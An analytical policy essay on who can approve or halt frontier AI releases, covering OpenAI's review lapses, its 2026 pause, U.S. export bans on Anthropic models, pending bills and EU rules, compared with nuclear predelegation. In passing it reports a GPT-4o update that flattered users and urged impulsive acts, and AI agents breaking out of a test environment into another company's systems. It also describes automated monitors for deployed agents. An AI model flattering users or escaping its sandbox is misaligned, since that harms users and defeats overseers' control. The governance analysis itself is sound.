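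### The GPT-4 test in India, 2022

OpenAI once had an arrangement close to divided authority. It shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its partner and investor, to review the most capable models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's procedures date from 2021.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* he had heard that the test used GPT-4, then unreleased, without the board's approval. He said the board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but reversed itself after the article appeared (Roose 2024, updated version). A spokesman confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board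 had not reviewed the test beforehand but approved it later.

The missing approval is therefore no longer disputed, but Kokotajlo is still the only source for the claim that the board did nothing. The board had the right to review the model, but Microsoft had both the model and the search engine, so it could run the test without asking. The board kept its formal role, but its approval came too late to prevent anything. Nobody has blamed a backlog of reviews. The case shows that whoever holds a model can bypass a second approver, but it provides little evidence about the effect of frequent releases.

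Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell the company's directors about the India test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI. He told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert hired by Musk's side, assuming the allegation could be proved, said no nonprofit board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. If the allegation is true, an executive exempted an update from review on his own authority,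 without the reviewers' agreement.

### GPT-4o's compressed tests, 2024

GPT-4o was the first major model that OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) states that the company could deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Sun Journal. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Fortune (2024) reports that safety testers had nine days. The preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.

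A member of that team said the week was long enough to complete the tests. The team had prepared by holding rehearsals and having human evaluators in several cities ready to start. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a useful safeguard because the team could object to the new version without asking the company to cancel the launch.

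Outside testing lasted longer than the tests for catastrophic risk. According to OpenAI, more than 100 red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested successive versions from early March to late June. About two months of this testing came before the public launch, and the rest came after it.

OpenAI's leaders still had the power to stop the release, and the advisory group could still recommend that they do so, but the launch date left little time for either. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." Lindsey Held, a company spokesperson, denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. The trouble came from a single deadline that the company had chosen, so this case too is weak evidence about the effect of frequent releases.

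A year later, testers were complaining again. According to TechBriefly (2025), which summarizes a press report, they expected to have less than a week to test OpenAI's o3 model. They had been given six months with GPT-4, and had found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the change "reckless". The sources were anonymous, and they spoke before the release, so the schedule may have changed. But their experience with GPT-4 suggests that a week can be too short, however well a team prepares.

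### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed automated evaluations and safety checks, and a small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had to weigh good measurements against the testers' unease. It later said that going with the measurements was "the wrong call".

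The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw an update this quickly, which makes a lighter review before release easier to defend. But the developer cannot undo what users have already done on the model's advice, and OpenAI acknowledged that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal decisions.

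According to the same account, OpenAI tested for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, only when it thought a model might be at the frontier. It used red teaming only for frontier models and risky new kinds of product. An ordinary update to GPT-4o could therefore be released without this testing or red teaming. This resembles advance approval of a class of updates, except that OpenAI was both the developer and the reviewer. The company expected the April update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance.

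OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one update, which it evaluates before launch. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the update failed because the changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. Reviewers could have approved each of these kinds of change in advance and still have missed the effect of combining them.

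The testers had no power to stop the update. OpenAI wrote in its account that "we" decided to launch, without naming a person or committee. Afterwards the company promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. These promises gave the company more formal grounds for stopping an update, and so moved it away from standing permission to release, but they did not give the testers a veto.

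### Release intervals and testing time

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that rate, a single team taking 21 days per review could have kept up. But the reviewers' full workload was heavier, because this count excludes OpenAI's other models and its smaller changes.

The evidence for 2026 is less complete. GPT-5.3-Codex was out by February 10, when *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the dispute over its release. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. OpenAI released other models between them, so those seven months are not a typical gap between releases.

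Figures for testers' time are even older, and the latest specific one comes from the April 2025 complaint about o3. There is no such figure for Astra, but OpenAI released it 27 days after saying, on August 7, that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. That interval is only a rough substitute. OpenAI spent part of it building safeguards, so it is not comparable with the week of testing for GPT-4o.

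OpenAI's reviewers may plausibly now have more models than they can examine properly, but these figures do not establish it. There is better evidence that launch dates shortened reviews of particular models.

Outside testers may also have a weaker role under OpenAI's newer rules. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws in California and Europe. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, considers it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework calls for third parties to help evaluate models, while the newer policy says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input. OpenAI has not withdrawn the earlier commitment, since the Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but the newer policy is the one California can enforce with penalties.

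### What the Safety and Security Committee can block

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a second approver is now its Safety and Security Committee. In 2024, according to The Decoder, the committee and the full board could together delay a release. The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when Delaware's attorney general made them a condition for not objecting to OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

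Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. During a period of rapid releases, the committee has gained formal authority to require safeguards and to halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings.

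The committee has also used some of this authority. Soon after the agreement, Kolter told reporters that the committee could request delays but would not say whether it ever had, according to SecurityWeek. In testimony at the Musk trial, quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also held up other models by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. In the quoted passages, he did not say which models these were or how long the delays lasted.

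The advocacy groups doubt that the committee can keep doing this. Its members are part-time directors, and the groups found no public evidence that it has its own staff. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, though the restructuring terms required a second by late October. The groups opposed the restructuring and are not neutral, but they judged that OpenAI was honoring the committee's right to halt releases.

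OpenAI had not published the contract that defines this right, so it is unclear whether every major release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. If releases come faster than the committee can review them, they are delayed under the first rule and go ahead without review under the second.

### The partial pause of August 2026

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 followed the warning signs about Astra and an incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. In September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described the pause alongside warnings from AI companies' staff.

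The interruption went beyond the two-week halt in training. OpenAI also stopped some internal activities involving Astra, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. On August 18, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that many other jobs were waiting for more secure systems. It restarted the largest run on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain.

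When OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model, it was following a rule it had written well before the model existed. Its 2024 scorecard for GPT-4o already barred further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted because it could not rule out that level of capability. Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, usually requires clear evidence before a commitment to delay takes effect.

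The rule gave OpenAI less guidance on when to resume. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before building such a model, but had not done so when Astra arrived. Not For Private Gain objects that the company improvised them. OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and the Safety and Security Committee's role is not publicly clear. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can stop its own work, but it does not show that anyone else could have made OpenAI stop.

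During the pause, OpenAI expanded its monitoring system. Automated detectors monitor a model as it works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This is also a form of predelegation, but it gives staff advance permission to stop an activity instead of starting one. The conditions for a pause can safely be much looser than those for a nuclear launch, because a mistaken pause wastes time and computing power, while a mistaken launch could start a war. People also have less to review, because they need to look only at what the software has flagged. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models.

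Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing development means allowing "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, with no fixed length of delay. Axios questioned how long the restraint would last under market pressure. Several OpenAI safety leaders had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. There was also political pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that the United States could not pause because China would not.

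### Use inside the company before release

Release reviews miss what a model does inside the company before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes how a model can help researchers build a better one, which then helps them build the next. Apollo Research warns that internal models may have weaker safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers.

Suppose reviewers block the release of a model that OpenAI's researchers have been using for three months. The research it sped up is already done, and the company may be close to finishing the model's successor. Unless the reviewers can also restrict internal use, their veto may do little to slow development.

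When Apollo Research published its paper in April 2025, much of this was a forecast. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing how AI sped up its own work. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) presented that account alongside a warning from the company's chief scientist about the dangers. OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". On September 8, five days after releasing Astra, it revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

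Faster research also makes the review problem worse. If AI cut the time between candidates in the invented example from 7 days to 5, the developer would need more than four review teams instead of three. AI could speed up reviews as well, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, but this would help only if the reviewers could trust the models doing the checking.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to models that only employees use, but its Frontier Governance Framework applies mostly to models available outside the company. The Delaware terms let the Safety and Security Committee oversee development as well as deployment. They mention halting a release but do not specify whether the committee could stop employees from using a model.

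Apollo Research recommends testing models for covert pursuit of their own goals before internal use begins. It also recommends that each developer set up a board to supervise decisions about internal use and a team to enforce those decisions. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not monitor all the training and other internal work in which its models used software tools. Since August 7, it has required monitoring whenever Astra uses such tools.

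## Government review of AI models before release

In August 2026 the US government finished rules for reviewing frontier models but kept them secret. In a Lawfare article that October, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the rules covered, who could read the rules, and whether they stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials call the arrangement voluntary, while Conner calls it a de facto licensing system. If he is right, American developers now have a second approver, one outside the company, which their own safety policies never provided for.

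### Voluntary access for up to 30 days

The rules come from *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with the developers. Under this framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end before these partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum length for the government's access.

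The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. The agencies measure a model's hacking abilities with a classified test. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The order says it does not authorize any mandatory license or "preclearance" for AI models. It gives no agency the power to stop a release and does not mention updates to a model the government has already seen. On paper, the government got roughly what Britain still had after 1946, a chance to give its views on a decision that someone else would make.

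The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part and that the review could be too short to find the dangers. The order also provided no new funding.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could do much more than give its views. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, and the restriction applied "until further notice".

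The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer that day to be sure of complying.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Amazon apparently warned them. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

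Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The government had already helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, along with the UK AI Security Institute and private testers. That early access did not settle whether the model was safe enough to release, perhaps because nobody had agreed beforehand on what "safe enough" meant.

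The government lifted the ban in stages. On June 26 Commerce let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes an official evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a controlled technology will reach the wrong people. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick also wrote about ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, a term that could cover much more than a jailbreak.

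DW reports that Anthropic had to agree in return to look for and address security risks, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. The ban lasted 18 days but gave the government a continuing role in how Anthropic released them.

### One secretary's decision

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for something. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Those letters concern particular customers. Just Security calls a ban covering every foreign national in the world unprecedented.

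Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis doubtful. The main regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, not foreigners in general. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses Fable, because the user gets answers but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

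The department's best reply is that models can be distilled, meaning that someone can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to the essay, this reply is unpersuasive because people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from the version that runs on a computer, yet that version is exempt from the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States. An earlier rule would have put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025.

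Anthropic had few ways to appeal. It could apply for licenses, but only to the department that had imposed the ban. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind these controls, exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond the statute. In a letter of June 18, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked Commerce which laws it was relying on and whether it had consulted other agencies as required. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, a week before the controls ended.

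Another Just Security article argued that courts would immediately stop any attempt to license AI models without plausible statutory backing. But Commerce had found a statute it could at least cite, and the ban took effect the day the letter arrived. A later ruling against the ban could not have restored the weeks customers had lost.

The 1956 agreement on atomic weapons also let one official change who controlled a dangerous technology, with no time limit. But it set out the conditions in advance, and the agency that would lose custody had signed it. Anthropic had made no such agreement, and no published rule specified what would trigger or end a ban.

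The government had a case for acting quickly. If a jailbreak had given criminals access to the full hacking abilities of either model, they could have launched attacks within hours, while a hearing would have taken days or weeks. A mistaken ban is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a power grid. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, sharply criticizes the administration but concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

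That justifies a short emergency ban better than one with no end date and no stated reason. Axios reports that the ban also hurt American allies by weakening their cyber capabilities. Because the administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, many people wondered whether safety was the real motive. A published finding would have helped to answer that question.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to set up a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

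### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On June 26, the day some organizations got Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners. It did so without an order, saying the government had requested the limit. OpenAI had told the government who the partners were, and RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, writes that officials had vetted them. Altman called the limit "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI also said such a process should not become the long-term default. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

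The Center for American Progress sees the ban on Anthropic's models as an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and says its author predicted this when Trump signed the order. OpenAI has not said that it feared export controls, but it delayed a planned launch two weeks after the government switched off a rival's best models, so the threat probably had some influence on the delay.

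For those releases, the government acted as a second approver, whatever the order says about licensing. It was also fairly fast, since the ban lasted 18 days and the wait for GPT-5.6 lasted 12, both shorter than the 30 days in the order. But these were two famous models in one summer. If a developer produced one candidate a week and a reviewer spent the full 30 days on each, the reviewer would have four or five under review at any time from that developer alone.

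RANE warns that the restrictions could slow American companies and help Chinese competitors. This common argument may have some merit if reviews take a long time, but a 12-day delay is unlikely to decide a race between countries.

The framework's secrecy is a bigger problem. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it. A developer whose model the government held back could not easily show that officials had broken their own rules or had treated a competitor better. The Center for American Progress imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving another's because his family had invested in the second company. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under secret rules.

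### Three bills in Congress

All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, which issued the June ban. They differ on who would test the models and what would happen after testing.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
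| Main rule | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
| How the government stops a model | It can block a dangerous model | It can withhold approval | It can block a model or issue an emergency order to halt |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, its main benefit would be to give that practice a legal basis. The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three, and it is the only one that would require review before the developer's own staff use a model.

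It would also let CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast a developer's models improve or the resources used to build them. Fewer reviewers would be needed if new models arrived more slowly.

The bills' effect on speed will depend on drafting details that get much less attention than the power to block releases. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss whether an update would count as a new model, or what would happen if a review ran late. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, a late review would normally keep the model off the market, unless the law counted silence as approval, so a short-staffed reviewer would be a bottleneck. If the regulator has to object in order to stop a release, the developer can release the model when a review runs late, and review by a short-staffed regulator would be a formality. The June order falls into this second category because nothing in it makes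 a developer wait after the 30 days.

An emergency exception could also mean two opposite things. It could let a developer release a model without waiting for review, which would resemble predelegation. Hospitals might need the model, for example, to find and repair flaws that hackers were already exploiting. Or it could let the government stop a model without completing the normal process, as Lutnick did. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act is the second kind.

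The bill would give the commerce secretary the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take 18 months to come into force. Until then, the government could halt a model even though much of the system for judging models would not yet exist.

The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. Under those conditions, Lutnick would have had to give his reasons in the June case, and a judge could have examined them.

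Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force, without waiting for Congress, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Updated models under the EU code

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers can choose to follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, to show that they are meeting the act's requirements.

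A developer that signs the code assesses a model's risks before release and sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The developer does not need the office's approval, so a slow review does not delay the release, and the developer decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Under the act's timetable, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to step in after release by fining developers or ordering them to restrict or withdraw a model.

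The code's rules for updates mostly do not depend on what counts as a new model. The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model's life cycle. The developer must reassess the model if it has reason to think its earlier case for safety no longer holds, for instance because more training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the developer made the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

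This is a sensible way to separate minor changes from major ones, but the developer decides which are which. A company that expects an update to change little, as OpenAI did with the April 2025 update that made its model more flattering, may see no reason to reopen its assessment. The six-month report would reveal some of these mistakes, but only after people had been using the model for months.

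The code's one allowance for speed is that a developer acting in good faith can send its full report up to 15 business days after release, if it supplies an interim report at once.

### What should trigger a review

Even a well-staffed reviewer with a strong veto can do nothing about a model that never reaches it. The simplest trigger for review is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can count before anyone tests the model. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times Europe's.

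Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold for training computation, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which attributes the claim to a statement by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, that appeared on December 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the total includes the later stages of training and that many of the models used "considerably less". Its author thinks this is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring computation.

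A reply to the post points out that the statement applies to "most" of the models, including some that advanced the frontier, so Fable and Mythos could have used more. A threshold of 10^26 might therefore have covered the two models that Lutnick banned and missed most of the others. Europe's lower threshold would cover more of them, but how many depends on figures that Anthropic has not given.

Any fixed computation threshold also becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need half as much computation each year to reach the same ability. A model that takes just over 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years, so it would no longer be reviewed even though it would be just as dangerous.

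Updates cause a different difficulty because California's law counts later training as well as the original run toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. If a model takes 9 × 10^25 operations to train and then receives three updates of 4 × 10^24 each, the first two leave it below the threshold and the third brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The third update makes the model a frontier model in law, though that update may be no more important than the others.

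A capability test, like the NSA's, would catch an efficient model that falls below a computation threshold. But someone has to run the test before anyone knows whether the model needs review. Keeping the threshold classified may make it harder to build a model that falls just below it, but developers will also struggle to comply because they can't easily tell which updates might cross it.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers track loss when a model first learns from text, and it falls as the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he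 was eager to work on shared measures.

Loss reflects what a model has learned, however efficiently the developer trained it, so it avoids the main weakness of counting operations. But Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. He notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. A developer could make a model much better at hacking in that stage and release it as an update without changing the loss figure.

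## What the cases share, where they differ and which safeguards fit

The eight cases run from custody of the first atomic bombs to government review of AI models in 2026. The table lists the time pressure people claimed, whether or not it was real. The last column shows whether anyone later regained control from the party that wanted to act.

| Case | Second approver | Pressure claimed | Who could declare the exception | End date | Who could see the rule | Control recovered? |
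|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of the bomb, 1946–1961 | Atomic Energy Commission | Short warning | Senior commanders or higher authority | None | Officials of both agencies | No |
| Eisenhower's advance authorization, 1956–1960 | None separate from the president | Short warning | A commander under attack | None, though authority lapsed once the president was reachable | Top commanders and a few officials | No, but he narrowed the wording |
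| The same authorization under later presidents | None separate from the president | Short warning | A commander under attack | None | Top commanders and a few officials | Apparently, by 1992 |
| Cyber operations, 2012–2026 | Other agencies, by objecting in review | Short warning | Secretary of defense | None made public | Executive branch, later some in Congress | Partly: notice, but no veto |
| Military use of Claude, 2025–2026 | Anthropic, by contract | Short warning | Nobody, because the two sides never agreed on one | Two-year contract | The two parties, later the courts | No |
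| Anthropic's safety policy, 2023–2026 | Board and trust, for some reports | Competitive urgency | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with board and trust | Comparison with rivals repeated in each report | The public, apart from redactions | Pause promise gone, but board and trust gained a vote |
| OpenAI's release reviews, 2022–2026 | Joint board with Microsoft, later a safety committee | Launch dates | Executives, in practice | None for the competitor clause | Policies public, committee's contract not | Partly: committee can halt releases |
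| Government review, 2026 | Commerce Department, in practice | Urgent risk of misuse | Commerce secretary, to stop access | None, but the ban ended after 18 days | Framework secret | Nothing to recover: the government gained control |

### What the table supports

In the nuclear and cyber cases, the people who wanted to act also decided whether the exception applied. For example, a commander judged for himself whether he could wait for the president. Two AI cases differ. In one, the commerce secretary used an emergency power to stop a company rather than to free himself from someone else's review. In the other, Anthropic's board and trust must agree before the company relies heavily on a comparison with its rivals.

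Almost none of the exceptions had an end date. The export ban on Anthropic's models had none, yet it ended in less than three weeks. Anthropic and its customers felt the ban at once and could complain about it in public, while few people knew enough about the nuclear instructions to object to them. Visibility may have mattered more than an end date, but comparing two such different cases cannot prove it.

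Presidents who had delegated their own authority could take it back, though slowly. Feaver and Geers mention a reported plan to revoke some or all of the nuclear permissions in 1976, yet part of the authority seems to have lasted until 1992. Separate bodies had less success keeping control. In May 1961, when the Atomic Energy Commission held less than a tenth of the nuclear weapons, it sent the White House a long paper on custody. Belk told Bundy that the commission appeared to want to keep its custody and had "chosen this rather poor way of saying it". OpenAI's safety committee is the exception among the separate bodies, and it owes its firmer powers to an attorney general who could have objected to the company's restructuring.

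The AI cases moved in different directions. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Pentagon replaced a supplier that had set limits, while OpenAI's committee and the government both gained power to hold up a release. The table also provides little evidence about frequent decisions, since nobody clearly gave them as the reason in any of the eight rows. The best evidence is still Anthropic's 2024 decision to stop having its board approve tests in advance.

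These cases are also a biased sample, since each involves a dispute over speed or control, and arrangements that worked without dispute would not appear. One such arrangement is NATO's rule requiring both an allied and an American order. NATO has no more time than anyone else to respond to missiles, but both orders can arrive at once, so the second approval need not add much delay.

### How well the nuclear comparison holds

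The main justification for nuclear predelegation, that the president might be unable to respond, hardly applies to AI development. A president facing a missile attack may have less than ten minutes to decide, and the attack may kill him, whereas a large training run lasts for weeks and its reviewers can be reached. The justification may be weakening in the military too. Feaver and Geers note that President Obama could watch the raid on Osama bin Laden's hideout as it happened, and suggest that modern communications could reduce the need for advance permission.

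Waiting is also less dangerous for a developer than for a commander, who may lose his forces if he hesitates. A developer can stop a training run and resume it later from a saved copy. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes pausing a run as technically simple and expects most of the delay to come from getting permission. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.

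Some AI decisions are harder to undo than others. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot get them back. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that for irreversible decisions, control is real only if someone can intervene beforehand. The nuclear comparison is more useful for these decisions than for starting a training run.

AI decisions also recur, whereas no American commander ever used the nuclear authority. This weakens the comparison in one respect, because reviewers can learn from earlier mistakes and rewrite the rules. But it also makes a loose exception more worrying, since a developer that trains and updates models all year could use it every few weeks until it became the normal procedure. Cyber operations are a closer parallel in this respect.

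The nuclear and AI cases are most alike in the difficulty of judging a rival's progress. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their haste. She sees a similar risk in AI and cites the alarm over the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Later analysis suggested that its performance was predictable from existing trends. People can sincerely believe they are in a close race and be wrong, and a developer usually knows even less about a foreign rival's unreleased models than a government does.

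Developers also fear that a lead will compound, because a better model can help build the next one. Suppose two developers are level and one waits four weeks for a review while the other continues. If the ability they are competing on doubles every eight weeks, the rival's will be 1.4 times as great when the review ends. If AI speeds up research so that the ability doubles every four weeks, the rival's will be twice as great, and if it doubles every two weeks, four times as great. These numbers are invented, but a fixed delay does leave a developer further behind as progress accelerates.

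Yet in each version the developer that waited reaches any given level only four weeks after its rival. The lag grows only if the rival uses its lead in some other way, such as to win more customers, get more chips or attack the developer that waited. A compounding lead is therefore a good argument for quick reviews but a weaker argument for skipping them.

AI can also leave people too little time to decide, but mostly when something has gone wrong and they need to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the speculative possibility that a system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes. Nobody could convene a committee in that time. This would justify advance permission to halt a model, whereas Eisenhower gave his commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

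### When the approver may be too slow to reach

When warning time is short, the obvious remedy is to make the approver easier to reach. In 1959 the US government set up a system called CRITIC to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the time these reports took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in the system's first year. The State Department still runs drills that aim to deliver a message in under ten minutes.

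An approver should also have deputies who can decide on its behalf, and it should choose them itself, because a deputy chosen by the developer would be a poor check. Having deputies costs money, since qualified people who know enough about the model to make a decision have to be on call day and night. It also gives the developer a reason to wait until the most lenient deputy is on duty. The full board can discourage this by reviewing every emergency approval within a few days.

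The two sides can agree beforehand on a narrow exception for cases in which even a deputy would be too slow. Burr describes one from March 1964, when President Johnson approved the release of American nuclear air defense weapons to Canadian forces. The approval covered only a surprise attack or the declaration of Defcon 1, the alert level that meant a state of war. Other people can check whether Defcon 1 has been declared, which is much less a matter of opinion than whether "time and circumstances" allow a commander to consult the president.

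An AI exception could work the same way. It might let a developer give an unreviewed model to named hospitals and power companies once a government agency confirms that hackers are exploiting a flaw the model can repair. The drawback is that sooner or later an emergency will come that isn't on the list, which is what the Pentagon complained about when Anthropic offered it exceptions.

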